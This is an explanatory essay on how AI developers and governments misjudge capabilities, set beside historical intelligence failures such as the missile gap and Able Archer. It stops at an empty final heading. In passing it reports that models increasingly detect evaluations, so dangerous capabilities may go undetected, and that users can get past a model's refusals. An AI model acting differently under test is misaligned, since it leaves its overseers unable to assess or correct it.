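# How AI developers and governments misjudge the capabilities of rivals, regulators and AI models

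## Who has to estimate whose capabilities, and why is it difficult?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and the governments that supervise them or compete through them, act on estimates of what other actors and AI systems can do. A company decides how long to test a new system partly by guessing how close its competitors are. A ministry decides whether to write a new rule by guessing what next year's systems will be able to do. A misjudgement here means a significant overestimate or underestimate of the capabilities of another actor or an AI system.

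*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, is a collection of essays about competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches or outdoes people across a wide range of tasks. One contributor, Karl Mueller, distinguishes strategic reality from strategic perception. Leaders respond to what they think a rival can do, so they might attack out of fear of a weapon that nobody can build.

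An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which a program processes enormous amounts of data and keeps adjusting the numbers until the model's output improves. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, while others keep the weights and sell access. An internal model is one that a company uses in-house, sometimes for months before releasing it and sometimes without ever releasing it. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability, which is usually measured with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models.

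### Four estimates

Frontier developers and states estimate their rivals' capabilities. They mostly want to know the lead, which is the gap between two actors' capabilities, usually stated in months. Brundage notes that this estimate also matters for company policy, because as of September 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said they might relax their safeguards if others did so. A company that wants to use such a clause has to judge what its competitor has built, and how carefully.

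Governments have to estimate the capabilities of AI developers. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how states could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that governments need to know when to step in before anyone builds a system able to automate AI research. To follow this advice, officials would have to know how close each company is to building such a system, but the people best placed to judge that are the companies' own employees.

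Developers also estimate governments' capabilities. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to submit quarterly confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. How much work a company puts into such a summary may depend on whether it thinks the recipients can check it.

Everyone has to estimate what AI models can do, including the companies that develop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis to which more than 100 experts contributed, reports that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

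A rival company knows roughly how good its unreleased model is, and a regulator knows how many engineers it employs, but there may be nobody who knows what an AI model can do. Brundage's two reasons are that the training data far exceed what people can carefully review and that researchers struggle to understand the models' inner workings.

### Capability, intention and confidence

Capability is what an actor or a model can do, and intention is what it would do. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Robert Jervis (1968) defined a state's intention as how it feels it will act across a wide range of future contingencies, and noted that an actor may not know its own intentions. An actor or a model can easily have a capability without the intention to use it. A regulator can have the legal power to block a release but no wish to use it. A model can have the skill to write malicious code but refuse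 nearly every request for it, until a user finds a way around the refusal.

Beliefs also come with a degree of confidence. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that a foreign laboratory has overtaken its own country's companies, when in fact it has not. It would be harsh to call that government mistaken, because it is uncertain. A second government that feels sure on the same thin evidence holds a confident false belief, and is much more likely to skip the hedging and further inquiries that doubt would have prompted.

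If Kreps is right, though, uncertainty can turn into a firm belief that the evidence never supported. She argues that the murky period before AGI arrives is more dangerous than its arrival, because states that cannot tell a rival's defensive measures from offensive ones assume the worst.

### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

The most obvious source of error is missing information. Intelligence services had trouble assessing missiles, but missiles are physical objects that someone with a good enough camera can count. Kreps contrasts them with AI, where the progress that matters is in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters, and where the owner can copy code, hide it or show it selectively. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection, add that the civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical, so an inspector would need access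 to a state's military and economic secrets to tell them apart.

A model's weights are a file that can be copied, so a lead can also disappear through theft without any outward sign. Brundage judged in 2025 that frontier companies were far from ready to stop sophisticated state attackers from stealing their intellectual property. A country that stole a rival's best weights would roughly match the rival, limited mainly by the chips it had to run them, and the rival might still believe it was ahead.

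Outsiders can measure some of the resources that go into AI development. Kreps lists tracking computing power, auditing hardware and monitoring the energy that data centres draw. But these measures may be becoming less informative about what models can do. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements increasingly come from post-training, the techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as refining it for specific tasks. Two companies with similar data centres and energy use may therefore have models with rather different capabilities.

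Models used only inside a company are hard for outsiders to assess. Competitors and officials can buy access to a released product and test it, but they can't do this with an internal model. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, regulators have no independent way to determine which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. These systems matter because developers increasingly rely on highly capable models for their own engineering and research, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes. The best public model is therefore only a lower bound on what the best existing model can do, and anyone who assumes the two are equally capable will tend to guess too low. Open-weight models are easier to assess because anybody can download and examine them, but examining them doesn't show what the developer has kept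 back.

Even a tester with full access can misjudge a model, because a test score depends on the tester as well as the model. Elicitation means the prompts, tools and effort that a tester uses to bring out what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues describe particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science from letting models use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before answering. A tester who runs the same weights with less computing power gets a low score and may report that the model is weak.

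People can also overestimate a model. Bengio and colleagues call capabilities "jagged" because in early 2026 leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but still struggled to count the objects in an image. A reader who sees only the science score will expect competence that the system lacks. Benchmarks also often miss important capabilities altogether, as *The Closing Window* points out, which makes it hard to infer the level of risk from the results.

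Testers also have little time. In 2025, Brundage wrote that the external testing described in system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's tests, risks and safeguards, typically lasted between a few days and a few weeks. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. The developer would then unintentionally publish a misleading result.

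### Why rivals cannot simply ask one another

People also mislead on purpose. The political scientist James Fearon (1995) explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why asking a rival for the facts tends to fail even when both sides would gain from honest answers. He was writing about war between states, but his reasoning applies to any two parties with a dispute that would be damaging to fight out.

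In his example, two states dispute $100, and each can fight for the whole sum at a cost of $20. If both put their chances of winning at one half, each expects fighting to be worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30, so any split that gives both more than $30 is better than a fight. If both are instead certain of winning, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split of the $100 can give both that much.

More generally, let one state put its own chance of victory at *p* and the other put its own chance at *r*. Once *p* + *r* exceeds 1, somebody is too optimistic and the range of acceptable bargains shrinks. On these figures the range disappears when *p* + *r* passes 1.4, since the two demands, 100*p* − 20 and 100*r* − 20, then add up to more than 100. (Before their war of 1904, Russia's leaders thought victory almost certain while Japan's chief of staff gave his side an even chance.)

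Fearon follows the game theorist John Harsanyi in holding that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. So if two rational governments disagree like this, the cause must be private information, facts that one actor has about itself and that others cannot observe. But this doesn't explain why the governments don't share what they know. Each should realise that its estimate leaves out the other's private information, and that by pooling it they would find a bargain both prefer to war.

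Each state also wants a good bargain, which stops it from being candid about its strength. A state gains by exaggerating its strength if the bluff deters a challenger or wins a concession. It gains by hiding its strength if disclosure would leave it vulnerable or spoil a surprise attack. The other state knows this. If state A asked for less whenever state B announced that it would fight, B would make the announcement whether or not it was true, and A would learn nothing from it. In Fearon's model, leaving aside cases where A picks its demands at random, A makes the same demand whatever B says, as long as B loses nothing by saying it.

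A signal is informative only if it has drawbacks that might deter a weaker or less determined state from sending it. His examples include mobilising troops and signing an alliance. Even these signals leave some risk of miscalculation, and they can add to it. A state that proves its strength by explaining how it would win also helps its enemy prepare. Kreps sees a similar problem in AI, where a state that commits to transparency may be at a disadvantage if another defects.

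If Fearon's logic applies here, a listener should discount most of what AI companies and governments claim about themselves, including both boasts and modest disclaimers. Direct evidence of how they behave is harder to find. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a role-playing exercise, held between 2020 and 2024, in which players act as governments and technology companies racing towards transformative AI. Players in the company roles tended to stress safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Deception was common even when the players had agreed to slow down. These findings are three facilitators' reflections on role-play under rules the designers wrote, so they indicate the temptation to deceive but not how often real companies give in to it.

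Private information leaves much about war unexplained. Gartzke's reply to Fearon, *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether war breaks out in a particular case is close to random. Fearon himself shows that a state can end up at war by misjudging an opponent's willingness to fight, even when the two agree exactly on their relative strength. He also describes how war can start when both sides know all the facts but neither can trust the other to keep a bargain. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both explanations to AI and puts more weight on the lack of trust, which better estimates would not fix.

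### How expectations shape the reading of evidence

Analysts can have honest information and still make a wrong estimate. Fearon allows that analysts with the same facts may reach different conclusions because the world is complicated, and *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* contains an example. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task that people do on a computer, better and more cheaply than people do. Their different definitions must explain some of the gap, but hardly more than a decade of it.

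Jervis would look first at what each developer or government expected to see. His 1968 article and his 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, start from the claim that decision-makers fit incoming information into the theories they already hold, and so tend to perceive what they expect. This tendency grows with the ambiguity of the data and the person's confidence in the theory. He cites an experiment in which Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed playing cards to people, and some of the cards were the wrong colour for their suit. People were slower to recognise the odd cards and at first sometimes mistook them for normal ones. Once a guess had been partly confirmed, nothing seemed to change it.

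Jervis considers this habit a rational kind of consistency, as The Cove's review of the new edition of his book notes. Nobody can interpret a fact without some theory, and an analyst who revised that theory after every odd report would soon have none left to use. But he argues that scholars and decision-makers err more by clinging to an established view than by giving one up too readily.

Jervis was writing mainly about intentions, and capability is at least partly measurable, so his argument needs some care when applied to capabilities. Still, his two conditions fit AI rather well. The evidence is ambiguous (a benchmark score from a tester of unknown skill, a rumour about an internal model), and the people reading it often have strong views. An official who is sure that a rival country lags by a year can attribute an impressive release from that country to copying, or to training aimed at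 the test. A colleague who is sure that the rival is level can attribute a poor release to concealment. Neither is being unreasonable, since copying and concealment do occur. Jervis says decision-makers must constantly allow for deceit, and that possibility gives both officials a defensible reason to set aside evidence that contradicts their views.

For the same reason, a wrong estimate is weak evidence of bad reasoning. According to Jervis, Winston Churchill and Neville Chamberlain both fitted each Nazi action to their own hypotheses instead of weighing it with an open mind, although Churchill turned out to be right. The view that later proves wrong may have had as much evidence behind it at the time as the correct one, or more.

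## How wrong were governments about rivals' weapons programmes?

Historians can now compare what governments believed about their rivals' weapons with what those rivals had. Five American cases from the 1940s and 1950s often come up in arguments about technological races. In three of them, scientists and officials feared a weapon or a force that barely existed. Before the first Soviet atomic test, they underestimated the Soviet programme. In the fifth case, intelligence agencies foresaw the launch of Sputnik but misjudged what it implied.

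### The German atomic bomb

In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran one of the main American atomic laboratories, warned that if the Germans knew as much as the Americans, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the first American bombs were due. Compton had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own colleagues and might have started earlier. The fear was also useful to him, because he wanted the government to speed up the American project.

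Compton was right about what the German physicists knew. They saw the same possibilities as the Americans at the same time, but thought a bomb would be harder and riskier to build. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl recount in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) that Hitler decided against a crash programme in the same month as Compton's warning. His armaments chief and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war.

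The Allies took well over a year to accept that they had overestimated Germany's atomic bomb programme. British intelligence, which had a source inside Germany, concluded by the end of 1943 that the programme was making no real progress towards a bomb. Its leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, was too easy to locate for someone working on a secret weapon, and nobody seemed to be building the enormous plants that a bomb required. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the American bomb, agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic attack was unlikely, but he refused to rule it out while any doubt remained.

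Better evidence came from Alsos, a mission of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the invading armies into Europe. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, searched laboratories and documents, interviewed scientists and had river water tested for radioactivity. In November 1944 he concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. Groves apparently remained unconvinced until the Allies seized the German materials and staff the following spring.

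The Germans had misjudged the Allies too. According to Time, Goudsmit told a Senate hearing that top German physicists had thought atomic weapons "a hundred years away" and had believed the Allies were even further from success. The British held Heisenberg and other captured physicists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. When news of Hiroshima arrived, Heisenberg at first didn't believe it. He told the others that a German official had asked him a year earlier whether the Americans could drop a uranium bomb on Dresden, and that he had said no with complete conviction. After he started to believe the news, he told the story again but said he had told the official it was possible.

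Each side seems to have judged the other by its own view of whether an atomic bomb was feasible. The Americans assumed that Germany was building one, as they had decided it could be done, and the Germans, who had decided it couldn't, assumed that nobody was close.

The American atomic bomb project cost about 0.4% of US gross domestic product in 1944. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, once it was clear that Germany had no bomb to deter.

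### The first Soviet atomic test

American analysts also judged the Soviet Union by their own country's experience, but this time they underestimated it. In July 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) told President Truman, in its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, that the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953 and that mid-1950 was "remotely possible". The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, before either date.

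The CIA's estimate of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb got worse as analysts did more work on it. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the estimate back to October 1946, when the CIA's predecessor gave a range of 1950 to 1953. Over the next two years, the analysts grew more confident and moved towards 1953, mainly because the Soviet Union seemed to be short of uranium. Prewar geological surveys showed no high-grade ore there, and Western governments had bought up foreign supplies and restricted exports of equipment.

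The CIA received good evidence against this view from a source at Bitterfeld, a chemical works in the Soviet zone of Germany. The source reported in January 1947 that the works was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States produced three to five tons a year. Pure calcium can be used to extract uranium metal from ore, and only a nuclear programme would need so much of it. Shipping papers later showed wagons of it going to a known uranium plant near Moscow.

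Analysts calculated that this much calcium could support up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But they thought the Soviet Union lacked the ore for a programme of that size, so they kept the estimate of its reserves and discounted the calcium. In fact the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals. Jervis would recognise the pattern, since the analysts used their theory to dismiss the evidence that should have made them doubt it. Steury suggests that many of them, as physicists and engineers, trusted geological data more than reports from spies. (He also claims that Heisenberg had been on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him, which the Alsos findings contradict.)

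Organisation may also have mattered. According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, Vince Houghton's *The Nuclear Spies* attributes American success in assessing Germany to Groves's central control over atomic intelligence, and the later failure to the lack of such control. But Groves himself was reluctant to believe the good news about Germany, which suggests that central control helped more with collecting facts than with accepting them.

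On 3 September 1949, a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive particles from the first Soviet atomic test, according to William Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test. The detection system had raised 111 earlier alerts, all from natural causes such as earthquakes. Laboratories confirmed that this one came from a bomb, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. Three days before the announcement, a CIA office was still circulating a paper that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

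The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the estimate had been wrong by only a few months, a figure that depended on counting from mid-1950. Measured from the agency's most probable date, the error was almost four years. The estimate was wrong partly because Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, which according to Burr saved the Soviet programme a year or two.

The discovery helped prompt NSC 68, a government report of April 1950 that called for massive military spending. It is hard to say how much of that reaction came from the surprise and how much from the bomb itself. But American estimates soon became too high. The historian Raymond Garthoff notes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that in August 1950 the CIA credited the Soviet Union with about 25 available bombs, when the Soviets had no stockpile of ready weapons.

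### The bomber gap

At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, ten new Soviet bombers flew past the stands, turned round out of sight and flew past again with eight more, so observers counted 28. Between 1955 and 1957, American agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers. According to Garthoff, it fielded at most 150, plus about 50 converted into refuelling tankers. He blames the overestimate on a shortage of information and false assumptions about what the Soviet military would want.

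The United States had by then developed the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach. At first, its photographs made the estimate worse. A U-2 flight in July 1956 photographed 30 of the bombers at one airfield near Leningrad, and analysts multiplied that count by the number of bases, unaware that the 30 were the entire fleet. CIA analysts later found, from photographs of the factories and other technical intelligence, that the Soviet Union was producing far fewer bombers than the Air Force had assumed. By 1958 the gap had disappeared from the estimates.

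By then the United States was well into an expansion of its own fleet that included over 2,000 medium bombers and almost 750 B-52s. The supposed gap helped the Air Force argue for more aircraft, though the Air Force already favoured a large bomber force because it had little faith in air defence.

The same agencies were underestimating other Soviet aircraft. They expected the number of Soviet medium-range jet bombers to level off at about 700 by 1958, but by 1960 there were more than twice as many. Garthoff calls this mirror-imaging. American planners cared most about weapons that could cross an ocean and assumed Soviet planners did too. But the Soviet Union had American and allied nuclear forces near its borders and gave high priority to weapons that could hit them. The agencies therefore exaggerated the threat to America and understated the threat to Europe.

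### Sputnik and the missile gap

The Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit on 4 October 1957. The launch astonished the American public and press, but *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) reports that US intelligence agencies, the military and President Eisenhower's administration all knew that a Soviet satellite would probably reach orbit by the end of the year. The Soviets had publicly announced their plans.

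The launch still made the agencies' forecast worse. Before it, they had expected the first operational Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. After Sputnik and the first Soviet ICBM test that August, they changed their estimate to 1958 or 1959, a reaction that Garthoff calls "somewhat panicked". Sputnik was good evidence that Soviet rockets were powerful, but it showed very little about how many missiles the Soviet Union could produce or wanted to deploy.

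The Gaither Committee, a panel of outside experts advising Eisenhower, warned in November 1957 that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy the American bomber force on the ground as early as 1959. The table below uses figures from Garthoff to compare later forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviet Union deployed. US intelligence agencies produced the national estimates jointly, and the figures given for those estimates reflect the CIA's position.

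| Date | Source | Soviet ICBMs forecast | Soviet ICBMs deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | National estimate | 100 by mid-1959, up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 in 1961 |
| August 1960 | National estimate | Up to 700 by mid-1963 | 209 in 1963–65 |
| December 1960 | Air Force | Up to 950 by mid-1964, 1,200 by mid-1965 | 209 in 1963–65 |
| June 1961 | National estimate | Up to 400 by mid-1964 | 209 in 1963–65 |
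| June 1961 | Air Force | Up to 1,150 by mid-1965, 1,450 by mid-1966 | 209 in 1963–65, 1,450 only in 1971 |

Army and Navy intelligence gave consistently lower figures, which were nearer the truth. The Air Force had the most to gain from a large Soviet force, because it would operate the American missiles built in response, though that doesn't show its analysts were insincere. The agencies also interpreted the same evidence differently. When Soviet ICBM tests stopped for a long period in 1958 and 1959, the CIA, Army and Navy saw this as a sign of technical trouble, while the Air Force saw it as a sign that the missile worked and was being deployed.

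The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the higher estimates by claiming that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". His government had in fact decided to deploy only a handful of its bulky first missile and wait for a better one. But in January 1960 he also announced that the Soviet armed forces had 3.6 million men, about 700,000 fewer than the Americans believed. The CIA pressed the American armed services to justify their higher figures, and in many cases they could not. The agencies then accepted that Khrushchev's number was substantially correct. By Fearon's reasoning, a bluff like the one about missiles should have carried little weight, but an analyst who discounted everything Khrushchev said would have got the manpower figure wrong.

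### How photographs closed the gap

U-2 flights had found no large Soviet missile force, but they had photographed only part of the country, so Air Force General Curtis LeMay could argue that the missiles were in the rest. Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed but wouldn't rebut it publicly, for fear of exposing the flights. John F. Kennedy made the gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign and kept raising it after official briefings that summer.

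Photographs from Corona, the first American series of photographic satellites, refuted most of LeMay's argument. The satellites covered far more territory than the U-2, and the launch sites for the first Soviet ICBM were too large to miss, so the absence of launchers in the photographs was now evidence that the Soviets had few. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, examined the photographs himself in early 1961. Within weeks of taking office, he told reporters that there was no missile gap, or that if there was one, it favoured the United States.

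In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to at most 25 Soviet ICBMs, when the true figure was four. (Belfield and Ruhl, relying on the memoir of the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, say the estimate itself was four.) Counts of American ICBMs at the time range from about 40 to 57. Garthoff adds that the photographs also led analysts to agree that the earlier pause in testing had been a sign of trouble.

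The United States kept building missiles regardless, and by 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos. One reason is that the military wanted Minuteman whatever the Soviet numbers were, because it used solid fuel and could be launched in minutes, while the early Soviet missiles took hours to prepare. The Air Force and its contractors also stood to gain from continuing, and Kennedy had campaigned on closing the supposed missile gap. President Johnson admitted in 1967 that satellite photography had shown the earlier guesses to be far too high, and that the country had built things it didn't need.

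Governments may never have matched their forces very closely to their estimates of rivals' weapons. Fritz Ermarth and Thomas Wolfe completed a classified study in 1973 for RAND, a research organisation that advised the US military. According to War on the Rocks, they found that the United States and the Soviet Union reacted to each other sporadically and slowly. If so, correcting an estimate will often change a weapons programme less than one might hope, and false estimates may have caused less of the arms build-up than their critics claim.

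### Was it a mistake to race?

Belfield and Ruhl treat the German bomb and the missile gap as a warning. In their view, leading experts of two successive generations believed they were in a race, sprinted when they didn't need to and later regretted it. Their haste brought nuclear weapons and ICBMs into the world sooner, and the Manhattan Project gave the Soviet Union secrets to steal. Belfield and Ruhl want policymakers to gather intelligence vigorously but be sceptical of claims about new races in AI, cyber weapons and hypersonic missiles. They worry particularly about AI because, as the engineer Missy Cummings has argued, a country can fake progress in it fairly easily and lead others to chase something unachievable. The Soviet bombers that circled over Moscow in 1955 misled the United States in a similar way.

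One reply to Belfield is that he leaves out what would have happened if the fears had been correct, and that sceptics look wise only because the worst case didn't happen. Nobody in 1942 could rule out a German bomb, and a Nazi monopoly on atomic weapons would have been so terrible that even a small chance of it might justify an enormous effort. Likewise, in 1957 the Soviet Union had just tested an ICBM and launched a satellite, both before the United States.

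This seems right for the start of the Manhattan Project, and Belfield and Ruhl accept that the scientists of 1942 were justified given what they knew. It is much less persuasive for 1944, when the project continued even though the evidence had changed. By then some of its leaders had other reasons to want the bomb, including its possible use against Japan, but those reasons needed their own defence. The same applies to American missile building after 1961.

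The worst-case argument also depends on overestimates being fairly harmless. Garthoff writes that American estimators believed they were, because an overestimate would only mean spending more than necessary on defence, while an underestimate could bring defeat. But they treated Soviet plans as fixed and rarely considered that the Soviet Union might build more because the United States did. If a rival reacts like this, preparing for the worst case can help to bring it about. The RAND finding suggests that such reactions were weaker than a simple picture of an arms race implies, so this harm is real but hard to measure.

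### How often do such errors happen?

Five famous cases can't show how wrong governments typically were, because people remember them for the size of the error and its consequences. Garthoff lists other, little-discussed mistakes from the 1950s. American agencies underestimated Soviet military spending, uranium production and, early in the decade, the size of the Soviet army. They overestimated Soviet submarine, fighter and aircraft carrier forces. Overestimates and underestimates were about equally common among these errors, and none had much influence on national policy.

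Single forecasts are also hard to score. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among national security officials, points out that a general who puts the chance of winning a battle at 70% and then loses may only have been unlucky. The usual solution is to collect many such forecasts and see how often they come true.

Alex Bollfrass, writing in Good Authority, compared four intelligence services' Cold War estimates of other countries' nuclear programmes. He calculates that the American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while the two German services were wrong half the time. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) covers close to 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether foreign countries intended to build nuclear weapons. About 80% of those that could be tested were correct, and accuracy improved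 from very poor in the late 1950s to very good in the 1960s. The paper attributes this improvement to the agencies learning from their early failures. The bomber and missile gaps therefore come from an unusually bad period, when American agencies had few photographs and little experience.

The direction of the errors is less clear. Bollfrass finds that since the 1960s underestimates of a country's progress have been ten times as common as overestimates. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) surveyed forecasts made since the start of the Cold War and found that most expected nuclear weapons to spread faster than they did. Independent experts were more prone to this error than intelligence agencies. The two findings may be compatible, because an agency watching a known programme can miss secret progress, while a forecaster looking 20 years ahead can easily include countries that never start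 a programme.

High success rates should also be read with caution, because many countries never tried to build a bomb, and an analyst who said so each year would make many correct predictions. Judging whether a country wants nuclear weapons is also different from forecasting how many missiles a superpower will deploy in five years, and errors in the missile forecasts did more to shape the American arsenal. The five cases do show that a well-funded government can misjudge a rival it watches closely by a factor of a hundred or more, as the 1957 forecast of up to 500 missiles did, and that it can stay wrong for years.

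## Why have closed leaderships misread their opponents?

A closed leadership is a small group of decision-makers that hears little independent or unwelcome information. Such leaderships have made some very damaging misjudgements, often while people in their own governments knew better. By contrast, the American agencies that misjudged Soviet missiles argued with one another, and a president could read the Army's and Navy's lower figures alongside the Air Force's.

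### How bad news gets lost

*Bureaucracies at War* (2024), by the political scientist Tyler Jost, studies how leaders take advice before international crises. In the ChinaTalk interview *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, Jost says that officials become cautious when a leader shuts them out or punishes them. They put less effort into finding out what is true and more into finding out what the leader believes, and then look for information that confirms it. If they can't do either, they write a report bland enough to be safe whatever happens.

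Officials in another agency might catch the distortion, but only if they see the report. Leaders who fear their own bureaucracy often have each agency report to them separately, so none can check the others' claims.

A leader may mistake his advisers' agreement for evidence. Suppose he puts the chance of an attack at 20%, which is odds of 4 to 1 against, and five advisers each tell him that no attack is coming. If they worked independently and each is right 80% of the time, each answer multiplies the odds against an attack by four, and all five together raise them to 4,096 to 1. If the advisers are only repeating what they think he wants to hear, the odds are still 4 to 1.

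Jost thinks a frightened bureaucracy can make a leader more confident without making him better informed, because people enjoy good news about themselves and don't discount it enough. He accepts that a sensible leader could, in theory, recognize the flattery and ignore it, which would leave him no worse informed than if he had no advisers.

### Stalin and the German invasion

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 with about three million soldiers. Stalin had received dozens of warnings, including several from Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo, and one from Churchill. Five days before the attack, the head of state security sent him a report from a source in the German air ministry, who said preparations were complete. Stalin wrote an obscenity on the report and called the source a "disinformer".

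Stalin's beliefs about Hitler's plans let him explain away almost any warning. He thought Hitler wouldn't attack the Soviet Union before finishing with Britain, and would make demands first. He therefore took warnings from London as a British attempt to drag him into the war, and German troops on the border as pressure before a negotiation. The Germans spread rumours of a coming ultimatum to encourage his belief that demands would come first.

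Filipp Golikov, who ran Soviet military intelligence, knew that Stalin had dismissed his predecessor and ordered the execution of several earlier heads of the service. In March 1941 Golikov sent Stalin a report that described possible German invasion plans in some detail but concluded that documents predicting war that spring were probably British or German disinformation. David Murphy's *What Stalin Knew* (2005) presents Golikov as shaping his reports to suit Stalin.

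It is hard to say how much of the error came from fear. Several of the warnings gave dates that passed without an attack, which made later warnings less believable. British intelligence officials had no reason to fear execution, yet they also expected Hitler to press Stalin for concessions, and did not conclude that he would attack until about ten days before he did. An open government could evidently hold the same wrong theory, but the British gave it up as the evidence mounted, while Stalin kept it until Germany attacked.

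Stalin mainly misjudged Hitler's intentions, while Hitler badly misjudged Soviet capabilities. The German army had expected about 200 Soviet divisions. On 11 August its chief of staff, Franz Halder, wrote in his diary that it had already counted 360. Fear of Hitler explains little of this misjudgment, because most of his generals were as confident of a quick victory as he was.

### Operation RYAN and Able Archer

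In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the Soviet security service, the KGB, launched a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, though the West had no such plan. The search was called Operation RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack".

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later described how the operation reinforced headquarters' fears. Headquarters sent out lists of signs to look for, such as lights on late in ministries and unusual blood drives. Officers abroad reported what was on the list, although many didn't believe an attack was coming. Headquarters treated the reports as grounds for concern and asked for more.

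The KGB also used a computer model to estimate the balance of power. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that the model weighted 40,000 military, political and economic factors and calculated that by 1984 Soviet power had fallen to 45% of American power. Markus Wolf, the East German foreign intelligence chief, doubted that the Soviets could make such a system work. RYAN shows that frightened officials don't always send good news. Andropov expected danger, so it was safer to send him alarming reports.

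In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which its commanders rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. New features that year included some American aircraft taxiing out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads, and forces moving on paper through each stage of alert. The wider series of exercises that autumn included an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe on 170 flights under radio silence.

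Soviet forces and their allies reacted on a scale that American investigators later called unparalleled. They flew more than 36 intelligence missions and grounded nearly all other military flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the alert and decided not to raise the alert level of Western forces.

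American analysts disagreed about what the Soviets had believed. A CIA analysis from December 1983, later published by the National Security Archive, concluded that Moscow was "playing up the 'war danger'" and didn't expect a clash soon. Fritz Ermarth, who had co-written the RAND study of the arms race a decade earlier, reached a similar conclusion in a 1984 estimate. Perroots disagreed, and in January 1989, shortly before he retired, he sent a letter of complaint to senior intelligence officials. His letter led to an inquiry by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders with access to secret files.

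The board reported in 1990 after reading hundreds of documents and interviewing more than 75 officials. It had "little doubt" that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt or respond to a NATO strike. It called the 1984 estimate overconfident and said Perroots had acted correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance".

Several historians think the danger was much smaller. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), used archives from the former Soviet bloc to argue that RYAN was still under construction in 1983 and that Soviet-bloc intelligence understood Able Archer to be an exercise. The two sides rely partly on evidence about different people. The board's best evidence is about military units, and a cautious commander may move warheads even if he thinks an attack very unlikely, so it is weaker evidence of whether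 Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, expected one. Much of the intercepted material the board relied on is still secret, so outsiders can't settle the question.

Whatever Andropov believed, the American government was slow to consider that the fear might be real. The Defense Intelligence Agency took a week to report the grounding of Soviet aircraft. When the British ambassador raised the matter, some American officials suspected that London only wanted President Reagan to soften his rhetoric. The State Department later requested a version of the intelligence estimate for NATO allies, and the version the allies received left out Able Archer. The board blamed Americans' assumption that Soviet leaders knew, as they themselves did, that the United States wouldn't start a war.

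### The secret American programme that did not exist

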